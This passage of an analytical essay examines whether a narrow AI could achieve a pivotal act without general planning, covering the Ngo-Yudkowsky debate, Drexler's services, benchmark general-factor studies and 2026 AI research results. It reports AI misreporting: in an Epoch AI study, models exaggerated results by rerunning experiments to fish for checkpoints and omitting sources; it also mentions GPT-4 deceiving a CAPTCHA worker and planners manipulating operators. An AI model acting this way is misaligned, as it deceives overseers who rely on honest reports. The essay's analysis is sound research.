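In the comments on the published conversation, one reader raised a problem for the argument from handaxes. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so anyone who does mathematics has to use faculties that evolved for something else. We would therefore see mathematicians reusing older faculties whether or not mathematics requires them. In Davies's formula, the observation is about equally probable on both theories, so it barely changes the odds between them.

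The reader still gave the observation some weight, because it shows that at least one design for a theorem-prover also produces a mind that reasons about people. People's success at mathematics also shows that their older faculties are sufficient for it, because if mathematics required special machinery, a species without it would have failed. But those faculties may not be necessary, since chess programs play without the general faculties that humans use for the game.

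Yudkowsky said that people who don't know how theorem-proving works will imagine that it is more separate from other abilities than it is. In a later exchange he compared this to a watch, whose hands might seem to turn at different speeds for unrelated reasons until somebody opens the case and finds one battery and one timing mechanism. Ngo replied that ignorance also leads people to the opposite mistake of lumping abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the brain regions that serve them, would be much more inclined to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

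Neuropsychologists have both underestimated and overestimated how separable abilities are. Shallice thought it was theoretically impossible for the patient KF to have a damaged short-term memory and still learn normally. Psychologists also treated poor card sorting as the loss of a particular executive function, when much of it may have been a general loss of fluid intelligence. Not knowing how scientific skill and planning are related is therefore no reason to favour either side. Only a detailed account of how scientists think could settle whether skill at hard science brings general planning with it.

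Ngo contrasted two rough pictures of scientific discovery. In one, the scientist deliberately forms hypotheses, tests them and chooses what to do next. In the other, discoveries come as flashes of insight, from a kind of pattern recognition that has little to do with consequences in the world. He thought the first was probably closer to the truth about human scientists, but perhaps only because evolution has done so little to adapt people to science. In sport, where people's instincts are much better, a coach decides what to practise and the player does almost everything else by trained intuition.

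Yudkowsky answered that the first picture is true and the second false. He argued that insights come to people who were looking in the right places, and that even scientists who look by instinct are guided by their earlier successes and failures. This is a good point about people, but it is compatible with Ngo's comparison. The coach and the player are different people, so a human could choose where to look and leave the insight to a machine.

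Yudkowsky also gave a human example unlike the savants. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, applied his intelligence beyond mathematics, forming opinions about politics and thinking carefully about what it means to choose rationally. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the oddities of human minds begin to fade at the highest levels. But von Neumann is one man, chosen because he was remarkable, and the striking cases on the other side have the same weakness.

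### Proofs, data, experiments and companies

By discussing one kind of work after another, Ngo and Yudkowsky arrived at a rough grading of tasks by how much planning each requires.

| Task | What it requires beyond the task above | How they judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that a computer can check | Starting point: a long search through symbols, with smaller theorems to prove on the way | Ngo expected a superhuman system without goals in the real world, and Yudkowsky thought one plausible |
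| Explaining data that other people gathered | Hypotheses about the real world | Yudkowsky called it more dangerous than mathematics, but perhaps less so than active science |
| Designing experiments | Choosing actions for what they will reveal | Yudkowsky counted this as planning, while Ngo thought a small amount would do |
| Running a company | Long-term memory, motivation and a steady purpose over years | Ngo thought it took far more planning than science does |

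Theorem-proving is at the top because the system never has to deal with the real world. A computer can check each proof, so the system doesn't have to persuade anybody or explain itself. Mathematicians do set goals, proving smaller theorems to reach larger ones. But Yudkowsky thought a fairly simple outer program could supply this direction, as it does in game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, while a trained network recognises promising steps. Such a system might be powerful without being able to think about itself.

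Ngo's example of the second kind of work was a system that studies results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, without having built or run it. Yudkowsky accepted that this removes something important, because the system's actions don't affect what it observes. He still thought training might produce a system able to do active science, if that were the simplest way to explain the data.

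Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most about experiments. Ngo thought a system could have a little of the ability to plan actions in the world, and that a scientist needs much less of it than a chief executive. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the facilities needed to produce any at all. As an analogy, he said that making one dose of an mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been hardly easier than making millions.

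Each of them is right about some experiments. A program can choose which of a thousand known compounds to test next by calculating which result would be most informative. This is not general planning, because although the program chooses actions for their consequences, it chooses from a fixed list. Deciding that the project needs an instrument nobody has built, and then getting it built, is much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. A system could do a lot of useful experimental work before it reached that point, which suggests that developers should expect the risk to rise as systems move from choosing off a list to planning of this more open-ended kind.

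### A pivotal act made of theorems

Yudkowsky conceded more about mathematics than his car example suggests. He said that if somebody could save the world just by proving theorems that no human needed to understand, building an AI to prove them would immediately become the most important line of research. He said he did not know how to build one safely, but thought it would be a lot easier than the alternatives.

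He made the point with a story about aliens who promise a safe superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. A system might find the proof by playing against itself and memorising a vast number of fairly shallow patterns. With enough memory and searching, it might never need to understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure that this would work, but it was consistent with his view of intelligence. In a comment on Ngo's essay, he added that he could easily accept the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe.

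This is a substantial concession on premise 3. It allows that a machine might have a skill that only a few highly intelligent people have, without their general planning ability. It is also in tension with part of Barnett and Gillen's argument, because they list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among projects large enough to require a system that pursues outcomes. Pure mathematics may be a special case among hard tasks, since the researcher never has to find out how the world responds.

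Yudkowsky did not concede any of premise 4. He knew of no pivotal act that consists of proving theorems, and no one in the conversation suggested one. A mathematical discovery could still change the world's prospects without being a pivotal act, for example by breaking the codes that protect banks and armies.

Ngo offered other candidates without committing himself to any. An AI could make a breakthrough in alignment research. It could help monitor AI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. Or it could produce evidence of the danger strong enough to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky replied that the first would require an AI that thinks about human minds and about building AI, subjects he considered even more dangerous than nanotechnology. He thought monitoring at the level required was politically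 impossible, and said the AI would contribute little to it. He thought the third amounted to superhuman manipulation.

His last reply overlooks that some evidence persuades people simply because it is true. If a system had taken dangerous actions in a test, a clear recording might change minds without any manipulation. His point about monitoring is harder to answer. If human institutions could do the job with a little help from a narrow AI, most of the difficulty is political, and the AI might not be decisive.

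These replies rested on the idea that the danger comes from how much thinking a task requires, whatever kind of system does the thinking. Yudkowsky said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. But if the plan is too hard for people to find, the system that finds it must have understood many complicated things and chosen a path through them. Ngo accepted this for extremely advanced systems, but he was more interested in the first systems to exceed human ability, which he thought might still have large gaps.

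Ngo asked Yudkowsky how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold already did very well. Yudkowsky agreed that a great deal might depend on the answer. He said that if designing nanotechnology required no new kinds of thinking, a successor to AlphaFold could do it and be just as safe. He called something close to this one of the more plausible lucky surprises, but did not expect it.

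Yudkowsky explained why in a later exchange with Ngo. He thought that inventing nanotechnology would require concepts that nobody has yet, and that AlphaFold has no way to invent or use them. The inventor would have to abandon assumptions that had guided earlier work, find new ways to represent the problem, work out which questions to ask and plan how to answer them. The inventor could learn little of this by practicing on a billion examples, because real tests are expensive and nobody can simulate the physics well enough. Ngo found the argument fairly persuasive.

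This seems to me Yudkowsky's best argument on premise 4, because it rests on the details of a particular task. Spending years in an unfamiliar field working out which questions to ask and planning how to answer them is general planning by definition. The remaining question is whether the system that invents the new concepts also has to do the planning.

### Many narrow services

Drexler's 2019 report describes a way to do large tasks without giving one system all the abilities they require. He calls a narrow AI system a service if it performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might translate documents, another might design a component, and a third might check the design for faults. Developers already use AI to automate parts of their own work, so he expects one of the services to develop new ones. Together, the services could then do nearly every task people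 want done. They would have general intelligence as a group, though no single system would pursue long-term aims of its own.

The proposal changes premise 4 so that no single narrow competence has to be enough for a world-altering task. People can combine as many as they need, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project combined specialists. Ngo similarly predicted that people would find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems for more of the work. If there aren't enough simulations to train one system, for example, they could train another to help produce them.

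Yudkowsky thought the example of an AI that generates training examples failed, because such an AI has to learn from examples itself, and if there were enough of those, nobody would need it. His objection applies when the examples can only come from expensive experiments. It is weaker in fields where a computer can check an answer with less computation than it needs to find one, since a system can then make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass.

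Somebody also has to make the overall plan. Under Drexler's proposal, people could ask several systems for competing plans, ask others to criticise the plans, and choose one. Ngo described a similar system, which receives a description of a situation and a goal and returns a plan, but does not aim to have the plan carried out. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer than a system that acts for itself. But anyone who gave it a description of the real world and connected its output to a machine would have the dangerous kind of system without changing anything inside it.

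Another reader of the conversation distinguished two kinds of planner. One looks only for plans that would work if people carried them out. The other also looks for ways to make sure that people do, for example by lying to the analyst who reads its advice. The first kind can still produce a plan with harmful effects that the analyst misses, but it isn't working against the analyst. Ngo hoped to train systems that spend 99% of their effort on the problem itself and only 1% on influencing people. Yudkowsky replied that if a system able to design nanotechnology spent even 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators, they would die.

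Dividing the work can also hide the planning instead of removing it. In his follow-up, Bensinger points out that several systems can steer towards an outcome together even if none of them does so alone. People who pass messages between the systems don't necessarily prevent this, because they may not understand the combined effect of the messages. Drexler's limits on time and resources would help, as would using services trained separately by different teams. Neither would help much if the people in charge approved whatever the planning services recommended.

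Speed will tempt developers to hand the planning over to the system. Barnett and Gillen argue that a project on the scale of curing cancer requires a system to learn new facts and skills continually, and that having people direct all this learning would slow it down a great deal. A developer who keeps humans in charge of the plan may therefore lose to one who doesn't. Being slower is a weakness in a pivotal act, which has to succeed before somebody else builds something dangerous, but it matters less for a world-altering task with no such deadline.

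### How machines differ from savants

Premise 3 moves from human minds to machines, which acquire their abilities very differently. One difference is how much they inherit. A baby's genes carry almost none of what its parents know, so every generation has to learn about the world from scratch. Ngo argued that this limit made people better at new tasks, and therefore more agentic, and Yudkowsky agreed. A trained AI system keeps what it has learned, and its developers can build the next one from it. It is therefore under less pressure to become a general learner, which favours premise 3.

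Readers disagreed about the cause of this limit. One pointed out that most human DNA seems to do nothing, so there should be room for more knowledge. Another replied that copying errors accumulate in any DNA that matters unless natural selection keeps removing them, so useful information is much harder to maintain than junk. Whatever the cause, machines' advantage is smallest in original research. Nobody can store a discovery in a system before someone makes it, so a machine doing this work has to learn as it goes, much as a human does.

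Developers can also choose what a system learns from. AlphaZero learned entirely from games it played against itself, whereas no child grows up knowing only mathematics. Ngo thought most of the danger would come from systems trained to achieve long-term goals in rich environments, and much less from those trained on short, bounded tasks. This freedom to choose also favours premise 3, provided that developers use it. A language model learns from text in which people constantly plan, bargain and deceive, so its training leaves out much less than Ngo's examples do.

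Machines are also easy to copy and enlarge. Yudkowsky could not absolutely rule out a machine that does science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though it would greatly surprise him. If it happened, a skill that is only a curiosity in a person might be enough for a world-altering task in a machine, which would support premise 4. But enlarging a system can give it new abilities, so a developer can't assume that the large version is as limited as the small one.

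A machine's limitations are less permanent than a savant's because people can add tools to it. A savant's carer can manage the household but cannot give the savant a new ability to plan. A programmer can give an AI system a notebook that preserves its aims from one day to the next, an internet connection, or another program that divides a large task into steps and supplies them one at a time. The original system would be as narrow as before, but the combination might plan well. Chater's point about shared mechanisms is therefore more worrying for machines than for people. If a scientific system already has nearly everything that planning requires, somebody may be able to add the rest in an afternoon.

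Savants also have human brains. Even a savant who needs constant help can usually see, move around, recognise people, want things and learn from being taught, and the savant's skill may depend on many of these abilities. Yudkowsky made a related point about his own habit of comparing AI systems with a "village idiot". He said the person in that stereotype is often a damaged general intelligence with particular parts missing, which makes that person a poor model for a machine that never had general intelligence.

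The argument from savants has a weakness that its critics seldom mention. A savant who could not plan would show that a human mind can have a great skill while missing one part, whether that part was lost or never developed, but not that the skill can exist with little else present. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins without vision, language or any interest in staying alive, so it is better evidence for premise 3 than any savant so far described. It does not show whether a system with so narrow a skill could invent a decisive technology.

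## The general factor among AI models

Unlike AlphaFold, which does one job, most of the AI systems people now use are language models that do many. Since 2023, researchers have asked whether these models' abilities correlate as people's do. If they do, the argument from correlation could rest on evidence about machines instead of a doubtful inference from human minds.

Researchers look for a general factor among AI models with the same method psychologists use on people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) as a test. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then extract a general factor, the single dimension that accounts for the most variation in the scores.

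### How strong the factor is

Early results disagreed on the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors were needed to describe how 29 models performed on 27 tasks. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used much larger samples from public leaderboards, including one of 1,232 models, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the differences in performance.

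Anyone can download an open model, adjust it a little and submit the result to a leaderboard as a new one. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries are variants of a small number of base models. Psychologists rarely face this problem, which would arise if their sample were made up of a few sets of identical siblings.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 by removing clusters of almost identical models, then models of the same size with similar names. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results, so near-copies probably did not create the general factor. The 12 tests, which were meant to cover fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge, correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for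 human mental tests.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they doubted that it was intelligence. It might reflect achievement, meaning knowledge and skills learned in training, more than an ability to solve new problems. Their abstract leaves the question open, though Krakauer reads them as favouring achievement. The tests could hardly have settled it, because one of the three tests of fluid reasoning involves identifying the most plausible continuation of a scene, which a model could often do by drawing on familiar text. If the factor is achievement, it shows that models which have learned one subject well have usually learned others well too. It is much weaker evidence of whether they could invent something.

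Two later analyses used newer models and harder benchmarks, with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from July 2026 and counted a model separately at each reasoning setting, so the 96 entries with complete scores represent 89 distinct models.

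| Researchers | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the differences on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 | 79% |

All these shares are above the 40 to 60% that psychologists usually find in people, but they depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the share at only about half. It uses a more varied collection of benchmarks, including tests of video understanding and computer use, and fills in missing scores using those of similar models.

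### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer's 90% figure comes from 19 well-known models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which consist of exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and PhD-level science questions. He also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period without the science questions.

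| Period | Models | Share of the differences on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models were starting to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in broad recall.

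Four models are far too few to show this. Even if four benchmarks were unrelated, chance correlations across four models would on average put more than half of the differences in scores on one dimension, so 64% is unsurprising. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor with so little data.

He puts more weight on a fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, measured on all five benchmarks with seven models in each period. He argues that general progress cannot explain the fall because each period is short. But one lasted 13 months and the other only six, and a shorter period gives models less time to drift apart in overall ability. This restriction of range would weaken the factor even without specialisation. Zhu's figure of 79% comes from nearly two years after the first reasoning models, so the factor has not collapsed, although the benchmarks are different.

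Krakauer also reports that models trade one skill for another, but the negative average correlation he found is not evidence of this. When he subtracted the general factor from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces a negative average. If five benchmarks contribute equally to the factor, each model's remainders must add up to zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark forces lower ones elsewhere. If the remainders also vary equally on each benchmark, their average correlation is exactly −0.25.

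However, the arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs stay positive. Competition mathematics still correlated with PhD-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. Those pairs may be real clusters of related skills, like the broad abilities in the middle of Carroll's hierarchy.

### How progress and size can produce a factor

According to the shared-machinery argument, models' abilities should correlate. Ordinary progress would also make them correlate, because developers design each new model to be better than the last at nearly everything.

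Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the differences on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks. Suppose that the figure was 60% for all of them, and that they had nothing else in common. Any two would then correlate at 0.6, and the largest dimension would account for

(1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68%

of the differences. Progress over time could therefore create a stronger general factor than the human one without any machinery that the tasks share.

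The range of models in a sample matters for the same reason. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. But it warns that some benchmarks cover models released many years apart. METR Time Horizons, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

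Researchers can control for release date by comparing each model with what its date would predict. In Krakauer's analysis, this reduced the share on the largest dimension from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the first factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of that change is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Release date probably inflates the factor, but a strong factor remained in both analyses after controlling for it.

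Models released in the same month still differ in size. Developers often sell a small, cheap version alongside a large, expensive one, and the large one usually does better on everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this in 4,395 open models, using 19 sets of puzzles that included detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation in scores that the puzzle sets shared. Size, measured by the number of adjustable values in the network, accounted for nearly half of the differences between models on that factor.

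Kearns concluded that the general factor is a proxy for size. But controlling for size reduced the average correlation between puzzles only from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest dimension still accounted for about half of the differences, down from about 62%.

Kearns's main evidence that the general factor is an illusion comes from a statistical model that includes size. In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. However, Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve that performance tends to follow as models grow. When he rescaled them without including size, he got almost the same three shares. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the factor, although a similar rescaling in Zhu's data made the first factor stronger. Kearns shows that size explains part of the correlation, but he doesn't show that it explains all of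 it.

It's also unclear what a link with size would mean. A school with a bigger budget may get better results in both history and chemistry because it can hire better teachers for each. The results will correlate across schools even if learning history doesn't help pupils with chemistry. Similarly, a larger network may have room for more separate skills, or it may learn more general methods that it uses for many tasks, as in the shared-machinery argument. Size would correlate with the scores in both cases, so subtracting its effect cannot show which explanation is right.

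### Shared data and shared targets

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who gathers more text, or filters it better, will tend to improve a model's performance in both history and chemistry. Hardly anyone trains a large language model on chemistry alone, so the samples contain few models that researchers could use to test whether ability in one subject depends on ability in the other.

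Developers also aim at the same benchmarks. They know which results customers and journalists will compare, and they can work on each weakness until all the scores look good. Psychologists sometimes worry about schools that teach to the test, but no one tracks a person's scores on 20 tests and keeps revising their education to raise them.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, suggests the contingent world. Early language models suggest the deep one, because training them only to predict the next word made them better than specialised programs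 at many language tasks.

Developers' spending is some evidence for the contingent world. They invest heavily in training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if any good training improved everything equally. But Epoch AI notes that such training might also carry over well to other tasks. The real world is probably a mixture, and we cannot work out the proportions from a correlation between scores.

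### Tasks that require a series of actions

The most important benchmarks for the argument about planning are the "agentic" ones, in which a model has to use tools and take many steps to finish a job. If models' scores on these were only weakly correlated with their scores on science questions, that would seriously weaken the argument from correlation.

Zhu's 12 benchmarks include four agentic ones, which cover professional work, command-line tasks, and customer service. Before the analysis, Zhu set a rule for deciding whether these four formed a separate factor, and by that rule they did not. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. A model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for about 77% of the differences between models' scores on an agentic benchmark. Those 11 included the other three agentic benchmarks, so academic scores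 alone might have accounted for less.

There are some signs that models' abilities are partly separate. Describing each model by three factors instead of one average raised the figure from 77% to 81%. Epoch AI found a weaker second dimension in its own data. Models score high on it if they are better at agentic tasks, and worse at video and very hard mathematics, than their general level suggests. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest and OpenAI's GPT-5 lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

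The Claudiness dimension was only borderline significant, and it describes relative strengths, so GPT-5 could score lowest on it and still be better at agentic tasks than most older models. The direction of the difference is still interesting, because mathematics and agentic work are the very abilities that a defender of narrow AI would like to separate. Developers' priorities seem to have separated them a little, even in models intended to be general-purpose.

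Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' answers to individual questions. They compared several factor structures across more than 4,000 models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted answers held back from the analysis better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 rather than 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate factors without a general one also scored 0.95, but reproduced the correlations between questions less well. A full description of these models therefore needs both a general factor and factors specific to each benchmark.

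### The lack of long planning tests

Even the agentic benchmarks test general planning only on a small scale. A model may have to find a fault in a program or handle a customer's request, but it doesn't have to choose a research question, pursue it for a year and change course when the approach fails. Most of the other benchmarks consist of separate questions, each of which a model can answer without remembering the others.

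Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to measuring what psychologists call executive functions by adapting three human tests for ten models. Two involved card sorting and pattern completion. In the third, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without rechecking boxes it could already rule out. When the tests were in text, the best models matched or beat small groups of human volunteers.

The models did much worse with pictures. On the harder search task, several scored close to zero even though they were given a complete record of their earlier moves. People given the same record scored about 98% on average across the search tasks. In card sorting, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they drifted away from it or returned to one that had already failed. This resembles the perseveration of patients with frontal-lobe damage, although a model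 that misreads a picture may make the same mistakes for a different reason.

Models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, so the models that did well at switching rules and searching efficiently mostly did well on the benchmarks too. Pattern completion with pictures was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. Ten models are a small sample, and these tasks, like the tower tests for people, have clear rules and can be finished quickly.

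Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model in the sample lacks, just as it cannot detect colour vision in a sample where everybody has it. If none of the models could pursue a goal for a year, they might all have improved at science without any becoming able to run a research programme.

### What the factor implies about a narrow system

The samples contain general-purpose language models and leave out systems built for a single task. A Go program, for example, is left out because it could not take a history exam. This omission is reasonable for comparing language models, but it removes the systems that would weaken the correlation.

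A small number of them could weaken it a lot. Suppose that 90 general-purpose models have scores on science and planning that correlate at 0.8, and that a researcher adds ten purpose-built systems. Five score two standard deviations above the average on science and two below it on planning, while the other five do the reverse. The correlation across all 100 becomes

(90 × 0.8 − 10 × 4) / (90 + 10 × 4) = 0.25

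The original 90 models have not changed. The strength of the factor depends on which systems people have chosen to build and which of those a researcher includes.

A statistician could also extract a general factor of quality from family cars, because the more expensive ones tend to be faster, quieter and more comfortable. Yet engineers also build racing cars, which are extremely fast and have no room for luggage. The correlation among family cars reflects what buyers want and can afford, so it would have been a good guide for anyone choosing from a showroom, but it could not have shown that a racing car was impossible.

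The general factor helps predict the abilities of models that developers build in the usual way. If a new general-purpose model is far ahead of its rivals in science, it will probably be ahead in agentic work too. A developer who wants a model that excels at science but cannot plan should not expect to find one on a leaderboard, and should not assume that a model is safe because nobody has tested its planning.

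The factor is much weaker evidence about a system deliberately trained on less. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a system's generality is how well it performs across a range of tasks, and that this need not come from a single underlying intelligence. An engineer could train a robot to play handball, badminton and polo without giving it a general "athletic intelligence". If language models are general in this way, training a system on fewer tasks might leave it with fewer abilities. If the shared-machinery argument is right, a system trained only on science would acquire that machinery anyway. Researchers would have to train such a system and test its planning to tell which account is right, because scores from models trained on everything fit both.

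## AI systems that are strong in some domains and weak in others

A language model can score well on nearly every benchmark and still fail at something most adults find easy. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls such models "savant systems", meaning they are superhuman in some abilities and below ordinary adults in others. She distinguishes them from programs that excel only at chess, Go or recognising faces. She counts a chatbot as a general intelligence, along with dogs and octopuses, because it can combine text, images and sound and discuss almost any subject.

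The chatbots Schneider describes can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they make up facts, agree too readily with their users and repeat biases from their training data. She argues that AI can go further without first matching a normal adult at everything. She thinks it may never do so, because developers have no reason to weaken a superhuman skill just to make a system more human. People who wait for a humanlike machine before worrying could therefore miss a more dangerous one.

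The word "savant" fits these systems only loosely because, unlike a human savant, a chatbot has a great many skills and some scattered faults. Schneider does not list poor planning among those faults, and she mentions a case in which GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired when it hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It would therefore be a serious mistake to take "savant" to mean a harmless specialist.

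### One scale or many

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept Schneider's argument and introduce the term "strange" for an intelligence whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the one people are used to. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They think any single ranking of minds is arbitrary because nobody can list all the goals and environments or say how much each should count.

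Suppose system A scores 95 on mathematics and 20 on running long projects, while system B scores 60 on both. If mathematics gets 70% of the weight in an overall score, A beats B by 72.5 to 60. If long projects get 70%, B beats A by 60 to 42.5.

The case against ranking AI systems by a single intelligence score is strongest when the systems are very different. A chess program can't navigate a city and a self-driving car can't play chess, so asking which is more intelligent isn't useful. The case is weaker for language models, whose benchmark scores correlate strongly enough for one number to predict much of their performance. But anyone looking for a weak pivotal act needs separate measures of a system's skill at the task and its general planning ability, which a combined score doesn't provide.

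Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging a system by one result. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but a program that labels images gets it wildly wrong. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to patterns people can't see. A program that makes these seemingly idiotic mistakes may still be very good at its job, just as people who fall for optical illusions can see perfectly well. By the same reasoning, one absurd blunder in a system's planning is poor evidence that it can't plan. Conversely, a machine with a high IQ score may lack the other abilities that go with such a score in people.

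### Famous theorems and open-ended research

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that the proof had passed several proof-checkers. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

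Hardly anyone can learn from the proof yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians are also still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

In September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a stronger result on the day of the Riemann announcement.

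Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, identifies the system behind the Riemann proof as Claude, a general-purpose large language model that people also use to write letters and computer programs. A language model also produced OpenAI's first solution to a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The Navier–Stokes case is less clear because it involved 10,000 agents, and some of the credit may belong to whatever divided up their work and combined the results. The Riemann proof also does not show how well Claude would have planned alone, since Alpöge credits the discovery to both himself and Claude.

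In 2021, Yudkowsky thought a safe theorem-prover was plausible. He later called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams raises the opposite possibility, that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents research problems without a known route to the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to find out whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had to improve on a strong existing method with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

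On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups exaggerated the results. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up did not mention Sol's reruns.

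The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither matched the method's performance. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, even though the method works. Knowing when to persist after bad results is a large part of general planning.

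Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, allowed six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked each paper's authors to grade the answer. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, argues that most benchmarks of AI research had covered only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

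These studies are small, and the graders in the second may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Epoch AI's comparison is also harsh, because SDPO is a success picked from the many ideas researchers try. A human expert given the same 3,000 hours might well have found nothing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness with a different method. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

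Training probably explains much of the pattern. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well, so it works best where a computer can score the result, as it can with proofs and programs. Nobody knows how to write a quick automatic check for whether a research direction is promising. Savants' skills also tend to lie in fields with clear rules and quick feedback, which strengthens the comparison.

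### How long a task agents can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and compared those times with models' success rates. The usual way to estimate a horizon is to fit a curve of this form:

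p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

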